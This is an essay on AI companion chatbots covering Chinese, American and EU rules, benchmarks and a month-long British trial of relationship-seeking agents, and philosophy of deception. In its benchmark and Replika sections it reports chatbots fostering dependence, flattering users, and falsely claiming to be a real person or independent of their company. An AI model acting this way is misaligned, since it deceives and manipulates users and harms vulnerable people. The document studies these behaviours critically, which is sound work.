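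Both sides have a point, and how broad the definition can reasonably be depends on the duties attached to it. It is reasonable to require any agent that people confide in to have a plan for responding to suicidal users, since a person in crisis may type into whatever chatbot is already open. Requiring a safety assessment before every new feature would be much harder to justify for a hotel's concierge chatbot. California's definition is broad, but the duties it carries towards adults are fairly light. China imposes much heavier duties, and its regulators narrowed their definition before finalising the rules.

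### What the Chinese Measures require

Article 8, one of two articles that deal directly with dependence, prohibits excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. The English versions differ on whether these are separate offences. Latham & Watkins' version joins the last two with "and", while Economic Information Daily's uses "or". If "and" is correct, a provider might defend an agent that made a user dependent by showing that the user's friendships had survived. Article 8 also prohibits using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.

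Under Article 10, a provider may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. The provider must also be able to warn about excessive dependence, give guidance on emotional boundaries and protect mental health. Neither article makes an exception for users who agree to become dependent.

If a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This could save a user's life or protect their savings from fraud. It also means the company may contact a relative of someone who confided in an agent because they expected privacy.

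The data rules require encryption and access controls, and let users copy or delete their chat histories. Unless a law provides otherwise, the provider needs clear consent to pass conversations to third parties, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in those conversations. Conversations with a companion probably contain a lot of this information, including users' health problems.

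Users must also be able to leave easily. When someone asks to exit, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. A provider that closes its service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, promptly publish an announcement. The Measures set no minimum notice period. Other provisions cover disclosure and reminders, guidance for elderly users, and a ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors.

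Providers must carry out a safety assessment before launching a service or adding related features, after major technical changes, and once they have a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They send the report to the provincial internet regulator, and app stores must check the assessment before listing the app. The assessment covers how many users the service has, their ages, how long they spend on it, and how the provider handles crises. But as Just Security notes, it has no separate heading for emotional dependence, even though that risk is what sets these rules apart.

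The regulators relaxed several of these duties after publishing their draft in December 2025:

- **Scope.** The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft (2025) covered products that imitate people and engage in "emotional interaction", without requiring it to be sustained. The article on scope had no list of excluded services either. Singer and Sheehan observed that this could cover nearly every public chatbot.
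- **Training data.** The draft required each user's consent before a provider trained on any of their conversations. Singer and Sheehan expected the regulators to soften this, since almost all Chinese companies train on such data, and the final version limits the requirement to sensitive information.
- **Crisis.** The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a seemingly private chat could make matters worse. The final text requires help and a call to the contact person, but no takeover.
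- **Monitoring.** Providers no longer have an express duty to assess users' emotions and level of dependence. They must still act when they find signs of excessive dependence, so a provider that looks less closely may have less to do.

The rule against obstructing users who want to leave, however, became broader. The draft applied it only to "emotional companionship services", a term the draft didn't define, whereas the final version applies it to every service within scope.

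### What American laws require

All twelve state laws require providers to disclose that the agent is an AI system and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. In California, a provider without such a protocol may not let its companion chatbot talk to users. The provider must also publish details of the protocol online and, from July 2027, report each year how many times it referred users to crisis services. Oregon requires providers to use clinical expertise in deciding what the agent does when a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis service details. Several states also prohibit agents from posing as mental health professionals, and most add duties towards minors.

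No American statute contains a general ban on inducing dependence in adults, according to Just Security. Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University who compared China's draft with the New York and California laws, attributes the difference to their assumptions about users. She says the American laws let users choose the form and depth of artificial intimacy and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach, in her view, treats users as vulnerable within such relationships and tries to protect their ties to other people. Providers can therefore treat an adult's attachment largely as the adult's own business in the United States, at least under the companion laws, but not in China.

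### Who can sue or fine

China relies on regulators, who can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, regulators can shut the service down and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if the violation harms someone's life or health. Other laws may carry heavier penalties, but under the Measures, closure would hurt a large provider much more than a fine.

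In California, anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. New York leaves enforcement of its companion law to the state's attorney general.

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's website confirms. National authorities enforce it, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when a system's provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

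Older laws apply too, and one of them led to the best-known penalty against a companion app. On 19 May 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced a €5 million fine on Luka, the American company behind Replika. It had ordered the app blocked in February 2023. The authority found that, at the time of the block, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did not check users' ages even though it said minors were excluded. It also found the later age checks deficient, ordered Luka to comply, and opened a new investigation into how the company trained its model. An appeal was pending when the authority announced the fine.

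The European Data Protection Board's summary of the case lists only violations of EU data protection law, none of which concerns users' attachment. A provider could correct every violation the Garante found and still run an app that encouraged dependence.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, in September 2025 to explain how they test and limit the harms of chatbots that act as companions. The commission issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they weren't accusations that any company had broken the law. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

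## Choosing how human-like the agent should be

Laws on AI companions mostly concern disclosure, crises and dependence. They largely let designers decide whether an agent for adults has a name, a laugh or an invented childhood. These choices affect how attached people become, though not in a simple way. In a month-long British trial, people grew most attached to a moderately friendly agent, similar to today's ordinary assistants.

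### What each cue does

*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 features that lead people to see an AI system as human-like, from saying "I" to having a face. The table gives the main benefit and risk of seven cues that a companion's designer will probably have to decide on.

| Cue | Example | What it does for the user | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Alexa" | Makes the agent easy to address and familiar | Brings gender stereotypes with it |
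| Voice | Realistic speech | Allows hands-free use and feels like company | Makes the agent seem more competent than it is |
| First person | "I'm available to help" | Keeps sentences short and natural | Suggests a self with wishes of its own |
| Claimed feelings | "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" | Feels like sympathy | Makes users feel responsible for the agent |
| Claimed past | "I used to live in Shanghai" | Gives users a character to talk to | Lends advice the weight of experience the agent never had |
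| Memory | "I remember you telling me" about a band | Saves users from repeating themselves | Leaves private details with the provider |
| Confiding | Telling the user a secret or worry | Makes it easier to confide in return | Draws out more than the user meant to share |

A human-like cue rarely does harm by itself. Akbulut and her co-authors at Google DeepMind trace most of the harm through trust and emotional attachment. It is reasonable to trust an agent's arithmetic because it is usually right, but not to trust its medical advice because the agent feels like a close friend. Someone who feels that close to an agent may also tell it things they would otherwise tell only a partner.

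An agent that claims to have feelings poses a particular risk, because users who believe it can start to feel guilty about neglecting it and may keep checking on it at the expense of their own lives. Lines like "I feel lonely when you're not around" encourage this guilt and checking most directly.

Designers can quickly remove some human-like cues, such as a name, a voice or the dots that imitate typing. Other cues come from training. Research cited by Akbulut and colleagues found that about a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training data contain remarks that would be false coming from an AI, such as a claim to have cried at a film. A team that doesn't want such remarks has to train or instruct the model not to make them, then check that it has stopped.

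Researchers often sort human-like cues by how people perceive them. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), for example, separates visual cues such as an avatar, identity cues such as a name, and communicative cues such as small talk. For designers, it is at least as useful to separate cues that make false claims, such as an agent saying it used to live in Shanghai, from cues that make no claim, such as a warm voice or a joke. This distinction doesn't settle whether either kind of cue deceives someone who knows they are talking to a program.

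### Measuring how human-like an agent is

A designer who wants a warm agent that claims no feelings needs to check what the model produces. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called AnthroBench. One language model plays a user and talks to the model under test for five turns. The user might be burnt out, for example, and ask what the agent liked doing as a child. Three other models then label the answers for behaviours such as claiming a body or validating the user's feelings. The test covers 14 behaviours, including the use of first-person pronouns, which is counted directly.

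The team ran 960 conversations with each of four models from 2024. In all four, more than half of the messages used the first person and more than half validated the user. Human-like behaviour was most frequent when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-turn test would miss them.

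To test whether these labels match what people notice, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many of the behaviours or few. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25, so the labels do match people's impressions. But the version showing few behaviours still scored above the middle of the scale, as one would expect if fluent conversation is the strongest cue.

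In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) test companion-like behaviour instead. They identified the behaviours that users described in 53 Reddit posts about AI companions and generated 368 messages that show them. A language model labels the replies to these messages. Some labels mark traits that reinforce companionship, such as uncritical agreement, human-like expressions, and efforts to keep the user talking. Others mark traits that maintain boundaries, such as pointing the user to other people or refusing to play a human.

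The four models tested all reinforced attachment more than they set boundaries. When a user wrote that the agent was the only one who truly understood them, Google's Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 said it was glad to help, then encouraged the user to nurture human connections as well.

Kaffee and colleagues worry most that boundaries weakened as users became more vulnerable. Claude was the model most likely to resist being treated as a person when messages were about love or friendship, but one of the least likely to set boundaries when users disclosed distress. This may not be as bad as it sounds, because some of the replies counted as lacking boundaries were comforting. In one example, a model told a struggling user that it was "completely okay to not be okay right now", which a kind friend might also say. Designers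 can't use a score that counts comfort as a missing boundary to judge whether the comfort did any harm.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) handles this better. Its rubric gives 0 for maintaining a boundary, 1 for a neutral reply and 3 for actively reinforcing the attachment. On the signals for dependence, ordinary empathy towards a distressed user scores 1. A model scores 2 or 3 only if it encourages the user to depend on it, as one did by replying, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7".

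In this test, a language model plays one of four users, including a recently widowed retiree and a married lawyer. Each begins with an ordinary request. Over up to 12 turns, the simulated user then treats the agent as more human, grows more attached to it, hands it more decisions, or does all three. In control conversations, the user does none of these.

Singh's team ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. Average scores were 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 0.4 for two OpenAI models, and between 0.8 and 1.0 for two Google and two xAI models. Even the highest average is close to neutral, but the averages include the control conversations and the early turns. When users escalated in all three ways, the xAI models and Gemini 3 Flash passed 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Models from the same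 company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that the company's training choices matter more than model size.

Claude Sonnet 4 both played the users and served as the main judge, which could have biased the scores towards related models. Singh and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 score everything again. The ranking hardly changed, but the ratio of the highest average score to the lowest fell from 7.1 to 2.4. Escalation significantly raised the overall scores of six models under the first judge, but only four under the second. A team can use such a test to compare two versions of its agent, but shouldn't rely much on the exact score.

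None of these tests shows how a person would have replied. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) applied measures from AnthroBench, INTIMA and a test of flattery to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and to human supporters in a collection of emotional-support conversations. All eight showed more empathy, validation and agreement than the humans, and did more to keep the conversation going.

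On several measures, the models differed from the humans most consistently when users stepped back from a painful subject. One simulated user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then moved on to schedules and coursework. When the user mentioned having to find a document several turns later, the model gave advice in case "searching starts another panic attack". Some people would find that attentive, while others would wish the agent had let the subject drop. Kwok and colleagues didn't test how users react, so a designer choosing how much an agent should remember has to test it.

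### The British trial

The benchmarks describe what an agent says, but a designer also needs to know how it affects people. The best evidence comes from a trial that Kirk and colleagues ran between April and June 2025, varying how strongly an agent sought a relationship.

They did this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer, and a steering vector is an extra list added at one of those layers. The researchers trained one for an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, on about 16,000 pairs of answers, in which one answer sought a relationship and the other avoided it. If *h* is the model's list of numbers at one middle layer and *v* is the vector, the steered model continues from *h* + λ*v*. At λ = 0 it behaves as usual, at +1 it is very warm and personal, and at −1 it is formal and distant.

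A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can override an instruction by asking for a different manner. In simulated tests, such requests shifted instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale and steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

Of the 2,028 adults who signed up for the main trial, 1,996 had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each to one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to an agent with or without memory. Participants talked to the agent for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

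The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The agent was engaging | +7.4 |
| The agent was likeable | +5.4 |
| The agent was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| The agent understood me | +10.3 |
| I am sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| I rely on the agent | +2.7 |
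| I am comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| The agent is more a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking agents 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. The gap narrowed partly because the relationship-seeking agents became less engaging and partly because the distant ones became more so.

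Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking agents. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the agent. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood, and those with a friendly agent enjoyed it less even as they became more upset about losing it.

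Appeal, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a human-likeness setting of about λ = +0.5 and were lower at +1. The median model released in 2025 corresponds to λ = +0.28, so a typical model already falls between Llama's default and the setting that produced the most attachment.

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the agent or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% did it. Some of this was surely politeness, but the odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. The goodbyes are weaker evidence about friendly agents in particular, because the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding agents didn't differ significantly overall in how often people said goodbye to them. Goodbyes were most common at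 the moderate setting but also fairly common at the coldest one. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest agent, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it, because people can go on wanting what they no longer enjoy. In the trial, 23% of participants liked their agent less as the month went on but were sadder each week to stop. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign that dependence may be forming. Roughly 25% of people with a relationship-seeking agent showed it, against 21% of those with a relationship-avoiding one, which is one more person for every 23. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking agent and people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one, at roughly 27% against 18%, or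 one more person for every 11. The group percentages are estimated from the published odds.

The main analysis sorted people only by whether each trend went up or down, so someone who became slightly bored and slightly sadder counts the same as someone in real trouble. Still, a provider with a million users would have reason to worry about a shift of four percentage points.

The friendly agents brought no lasting benefit to offset this. People's mood was about 2.5 points better after talking to a friendly agent than after talking to a distant one, but this advantage shrank over the month. The researchers found no effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and connection to others). People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group,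 the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same, so people who discussed emotional topics may have missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed. However, the comparison with the single-session group wasn't randomised.

The trial has several limits. It used Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the leading models at the time, and a better model might be better company or harder to give up. The participants were ordinary adults, so the averages could hide benefits to lonely people and harm to vulnerable ones. Conversations were short and researchers paid people to have them, while a devoted user may talk for hours unprompted. Some of the sadness in the final week may have been about the end of a pleasant paid task, though that wouldn't explain why sadness rose faster with friendlier agents.

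The trial's biggest limit for designers is that the vector changed many things at once. It increased humour, confiding, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows of interest in the user. The model's score on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, also rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. So the trial can't show whether users would become less attached to an agent that kept its humour but stopped claiming feelings.

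### Experiments that change fewer cues

Other recent experiments varied fewer features, but they were much shorter or measured other outcomes. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied two aspects of a chatbot's design with users in several countries. People found the version with both features more human-like than the version with neither, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious, so a plainer agent needn't seem less capable. The effect on human-likeness wasn't significant in Egypt, India or Japan. These country comparisons were exploratory, but they are a reason to test a design in each place where people will use it.

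Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Letting people create a picture for the chatbot increased their rapport with it, but explained only about 4% of the variation in rapport. For some participants, the chatbot also copied their language style turn by turn, as people unconsciously do with those they get on with. These participants were less satisfied than those whose chatbot kept a steady style, and judged their chatbot less adaptive. Brandt and Wang suspect that the copying made the chatbot seem to have no stable character. Designers can probably leave out this human-like but hidden mimicry without disappointing users.

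*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) uses a study design closer to what designers of companions need. It varies the chatbot's identity (a robot picture and the name "AI-Bot-002", or a human silhouette and the name "Jamie") separately from its emotional language and its emojis. A month-long study that used this approach and measured attachment would give designers a much better idea of which cues to remove.

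### Removing human-like cues by default

In *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, Luria (2025) argues that all chatbots could be less human-like by default without necessarily becoming less useful. Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, wants to remove the well-timed "hmm", pauses that suggest thought, and statements that the agent enjoys talking to the user. Luria compares these features to dark patterns, the tricks that apps and websites use to manipulate people.

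Luria's main reason is that most users already know they aren't talking to a human and feel a connection anyway. If so, telling users that the agent is an AI doesn't solve the problem, and the design itself has to change. There is a precedent in robotics, where researchers build some robots not to look human so that people form a better idea of what the robots can do.

The British trial supports this position more than one might expect. People found the distant agents just as helpful, came to like them more over the month, and were no worse off without the friendly ones. Defaults also matter a great deal, because a lonely person who is becoming dependent on a charming agent is probably especially unlikely to change the settings to make it less charming.

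But people in the trial felt much less understood by the distant agents, and someone who doesn't feel understood may stop talking just when the agent could have told them where to get help. Designers also can't remove every human-like cue, because natural language is itself one. Luria thinks a companion can offer emotional support without saying "I also feel that way sometimes."

### Keeping warmth without a false inner life

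That example is a false statement about the agent's inner life, and some designers would remove only statements of this kind. Their agent could be kind, patient and even funny, but it would never say it was lonely, had a brother, or had been thinking about the user all day. This position is appealing because it keeps the considerate replies a distressed person needs and drops only claims that nobody needs to hear. It is also easy to enforce, because a reviewer can find claimed feelings in transcripts much more reliably than excessive charm.

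Some evidence suggests that models can do this. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the two Claude models almost never accepted a user's suggestion that they had a mind or a body. Their highest scores were for joining in when users repeatedly sought reassurance, which the researchers think is consistent with ordinary empathy. *CompanionBench* (2026), another test of companions, also distinguishes real support from a performance of warmth, and reports that leading models fail mostly on support. A provider could therefore improve its agent by making its help better, without changing how it displays feeling.

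Nobody seems to have tested whether people become less attached to such an agent, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Kirk and colleagues suggest that claims of lived experience and excessive emotion may have put people off at the +1 setting. If so, removing them could bring a very effusive agent closer to +0.5, where attachment was strongest, making it more honest but also harder to leave. The position addresses the complaint that agents lie about themselves, but a team that adopts it still has to watch for dependence.

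### Keeping a richly human-like agent

Others think a companion is worth having because it is human-like. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) describes arguments that human-like agents can support people's autonomy and wellbeing, include people who find formal interfaces intimidating, and help with recovery from trauma. It also found that most ethical writing on the subject is about risks. Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on text-based agents, summarised in the same review, found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on people's attitudes, rapport, trust and behaviour. Some Replika users have also said that it stopped them thinking about suicide.

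An adult's own choice also matters. A person who asks an agent to play a ship's captain has asked for fiction, and an agent that keeps interrupting to say it has never been to sea plays the part badly. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people who configured an agent's personality often described the result as warm and attentive, and they came to trust it more. Defenders can add that the British trial provides little evidence about the people a companion is mainly for. A friendly agent that does nothing for the average adult might still help a housebound widower a lot.

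Making an agent more human-like might benefit users, but the evidence so far is weak. Klein's outcomes mostly show that people respond socially to human-like cues, which critics accept and regard as the problem. More rapport and trust are good for users only if the agent deserves the trust and the rapport leads to some further benefit. The cues also backfire in some settings, for example by making angry customers angrier. A provider that says its agent's human-likeness helps lonely people could test the claim by giving them more and less human-like versions for several months, and it should be willing to publish the result.

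Rich cues are therefore much easier to justify in a companion app whose users have asked for a character than in a general assistant. People mostly use an assistant to get something done, and in the trial the friendlier agents were no more helpful. A warm tone without claims of having feelings seems a sensible default for an assistant. In either product, it is hard to justify an agent saying it suffers when the user is away, unless the user has explicitly asked for that as part of a story.

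### One reply at three levels

Suppose a woman writes to an agent at 11 p.m. that her sister has ignored her calls since they argued a week ago, and that she feels sick about it.

A very human-like agent might reply: "Oh no, that breaks my heart. My brother and I once went a month without speaking, and I remember how awful the evenings were. I've been thinking about you all day. I'll always be here for you, whatever she does."

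A warm agent that doesn't claim an inner life might reply: "That sounds miserable, especially after a whole week. You've kept calling, so she obviously matters to you. Would it help to work out what you'd like to say to her, or would you rather just tell me what happened? If someone knows you both, they might be a good person to ring tomorrow."

A plain agent might reply: "A week of silence after an argument is upsetting, but it doesn't always mean the relationship is over. You could send a short message that doesn't ask for an answer, or call a relative who knows you both. This tool can draft the message if you type a sentence saying what the argument was about."

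The first reply would probably be the most comforting for a minute or two. But it contains an invented brother, an invented day of worry, and a promise to be there always, which only the provider could keep. It ends by presenting the agent as more dependable than the sister, and it contains no suggestion of what the woman could do about the quarrel.

The second reply makes no claims about the agent's feelings or past, but it is still quite human-like. Kaffee and colleagues say phrases such as "That sounds difficult" help make a program feel like company, and asking her what happened invites her to confide in it. If she comes back every night for a month, the team won't be able to tell from the wording whether that is good for her.

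The third reply gives the same practical advice without using "I" or "me", and Luria's proposal would allow a slightly warmer version. The third reply's weakness is that she may close the app after reading it. She may then lie awake or ring the relative. A team that judged the three replies by how long she kept typing would count both outcomes as failures.

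## Checking whether the attachment rests on a false belief

A user may know that she is typing to a program, but a human-like reply could still mislead her by claiming that the program worried about her all day and will always be there. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, points out that a chatbot can deceive people who understand that it is artificial. Designers who want to know whether users' attachment rests on a false belief therefore need to specify which belief they are checking, such as that the chatbot is human, that it worries about the user, or that it will always be available.

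### What a user could be wrong about

A man who talks to a companion app every evening might believe that it is human, has feelings, cares about him in particular, will stay, or serves him rather than the company that sells it. He could know that it isn't human and still be wrong about all the rest.

In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) describe people who feel that a chatbot understands them even though they know it doesn't. Bhat and Long audited six popular chatbots and found many features that encourage this feeling, such as the phrase "I'm here for you", but little that corrects it.

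"It cares about me" can mean that the agent has feelings for the user, or only that it reliably responds to what is good for him, as a decent nurse does even on a day when she feels nothing. An agent might respond this way without having feelings for the user. Some of the American users who agreed that AI cares about their well-being may have meant only that it responds this way.

Whether the agent will stay and whom it serves are ordinary questions about a business, but the agent may answer them falsely. In September 2023, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks and kept a journal. One Replika claimed that it was independent of the company that made it and that the company had no part in its conversations. Another described itself as "a real person in your phone" and, when its user objected, said instead that it was a digital being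 with emotions.

### The argument that users delude themselves

The classic argument against artificial companions is about robot pets. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, discusses products like Sony's AIBO, a plastic dog with six programmed "emotions" that promotional material called "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Some researchers hoped that such robots would comfort lonely old people. Sparrow thinks this hope is misguided, for reasons that apply equally well to a companion app:

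1. The most valuable things a pet offers, such as companionship and affection, require an animal with experiences of its own.
2. A robot has no experiences and only imitates a creature that does.
3. An owner can therefore seem to get these things from a robot only by believing that it loves them back. Owners who admit that it is a machine, yet love it as they would a dog, must hold this belief subconsciously.
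4. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. It is a weak duty, but they breach it when they devote time and energy to a worthless relationship.
5. The owner is foolish rather than unethical. A designer who intends the delusion, or could foresee it, wrongs the owner.

Sparrow supports this with a version of the "experience machine" thought experiment. In it, we connect a bedridden grandmother to a virtual world of dances and skiing trips, and she is delighted with her new social life. Sparrow argues that few people would think this an acceptable response to her isolation, even if she knew it was a simulation and preferred it.

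The third step of Sparrow's argument is the weakest. He infers a hidden false belief from the owner's affection, so no owner could show that they love the robot without holding that belief. The Stanford experiments on politeness to computers also suggest that people respond socially to machines without any such belief. Some benefits don't depend on the belief either. Writing to a chatbot about a quarrel can help someone think about it, whether or not the chatbot understands.

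Sparrow could accept that last point, because he does not object to robots as toys or entertainment. His argument is strongest against products whose appeal depends on the user feeling loved. If a person would lose interest once fully convinced that nobody was there, their attachment rests on a false belief.

Kaczmarek, in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?*, defends a milder version. She imagines a man who knows that his AI girlfriend is a bot but lets himself be charmed when it acts as if it adores him, and feels less lonely and more attractive. She thinks this goes against a duty to try not to be wrong about ourselves and the world, even if it does no harm. But other values can outweigh the duty, and people who breach it rarely deserve blame. A stranger is not entitled to tell the man that he shouldn't settle for a simulation, though the man may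 be entitled to tell himself so.

This seems a fairer judgement of users than Sparrow's charge that their sentimentality is "morally deplorable". But Kaczmarek is lenient only towards users, not designers. If the company made the chatbot girlfriend affectionate in order to sell the user the premium version or extract private data, she regards the chatbot as plainly deceptive, even though he knew all along that it was a bot.

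### False beliefs and autonomy

Sparrow and Kaczmarek are mainly concerned with what users owe themselves. Marchegiani (2025) instead argues that false beliefs about chatbots undermine users' autonomy, or control over their own lives. Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, who wrote IEEE's white paper on deception, trace a similar idea to Arthur Schopenhauer. He held that lies, like violence, make a person serve someone else's will, but do so by distorting the person's understanding.

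A man might turn down a dinner invitation because his AI companion has told him that it gets lonely. Nobody forces him to stay in, and he does it out of kindness, but his decision rests on the product's false claim.

This argument doesn't rely on a duty to be accurate, which makes it easier to accept. It is also limited, because a false belief undermines only the decisions that depend on it. If the man would have stayed at home anyway, or enjoys the line about loneliness as a joke, he still chose for himself how to spend the evening. Whether such beliefs also invalidate his consent to the relationship is a separate question.

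### Three ways a robot can deceive

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher argues that critics treat different kinds of deception as one. He says a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal, and doing so serves a further purpose of the robot or someone behind it. He sorts cases by what the signal misrepresents. The examples below adapt his categories to a companion app.

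| Danaher's term | What the signal misrepresents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state deception | Something in the outside world | Telling a user that her friends are tired of her |
| Superficial state deception | A capacity or state that the agent lacks | "I missed you" |
| Hidden state deception | A capacity or state that the agent has and conceals | Seeming to keep a secret while recording it for advertisers |

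Danaher is not very concerned about superficial states, because of his view of friendship, but he is much more critical of hidden ones. He recommends asking whose motives the signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano secretly writes the letters that make Roxane fall in love with another man. For a companion app, the question is whether the sympathetic voice is meant to benefit the user or to increase the company's sales.

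Danaher thinks that when a provider markets a robot as a friend, the robot takes on a friend's duty of loyalty and betrays the user if it harms them by hiding things from them. The provider can't defend this as loyalty to the company, because the company isn't part of the friendship.

Critics who think friendship with a robot is fake can still explain what is especially bad about the robot's betrayal. Danaher argues that they can't, because robots can betray people only if the friendship was real. But a confidence trickster who invents a loving fiancée and empties a man's bank account has wronged him badly, even though she never existed. A company that betrays users through a robot has likewise invited their trust and abused it, which is also the basis of Erickson's case for a fiduciary duty.

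Danaher's definition requires a further purpose, but Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception needs no intention, because people can form false beliefs that nobody meant to give them. This matters for language models, whose statements about having feelings may be a side effect of training. If so, the provider didn't set out to trick anyone, but once it has read the transcripts, it can no longer claim that it doesn't know.

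### Judging a friend by behaviour

Danaher's tolerance of superficial states rests on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can look into another person's mind. Danaher's partner can judge whether he loves her only by what he does, and if his behaviour doesn't fit his professed feelings, she has good reason to doubt them. He argues that whether something has biological tissue or a brain shouldn't outweigh such evidence. If a robot behaves like a friend, consistently and in enough different ways, people are justified in treating it as one. He claims only that behaviour is our best evidence of feelings, not that feelings are nothing but behaviour.

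In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), Danaher concludes that robots can meet even the demanding Aristotelian ideal of friendship, and that those who disagree should still accept robots in lesser roles. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* makes the more modest claim that friendship comes in degrees and that people can already have some degree of it with a robot.

The argument is right that it is odd to demand proof from a machine that we never demand from a neighbour. But behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling in a language model than in a person or a dog. A model may produce "I missed you" simply because people write it in the text it was trained on, whereas a dog doesn't learn to whimper from recordings of other dogs.

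Current companions also tend to fail Danaher's own test of consistency. The Replikas that Monti and colleagues used proposed marathons, yoga and shared cookies, then apologised for mixing things up when challenged. One researcher asked for a friendly selfie and got a blurred romantic one, with a prompt to pay to unblur it. Under behaviourism, that sales prompt counts as evidence alongside the kind words. Danaher holds that a robot that signals affection but acts against its user's interests may be a false friend. Designers can use this standard even if they doubt that machines will ever be true friends.

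### Fiction and play

People cry over characters in novels without believing that the characters exist. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, uses philosophical work on such emotions to reject the charge that affection for robot pets is sentimental. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares these technologies with stage magic. A magician's audience enjoys an illusion it helps to create, so Coeckelbergh prefers to ask whether the performance is good, ethically as well as technically.

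The view that users are pretending answers Sparrow better than behaviourism does, because it explains how users can have real feelings without a false belief. But it applies only to people who are actually pretending. In a thesis on robot friendship, Hornsby separates users who believe a robot is their friend, whom she considers delusional, from those who make believe that it is, who are playing a game. Shevlin, in *All too human? Identifying and mitigating ethical risks of Social AI*, similarly distinguishes "ironic" from sincere anthropomorphism. He expects sincere believers to be in more danger of putting the agent ahead of human friends.

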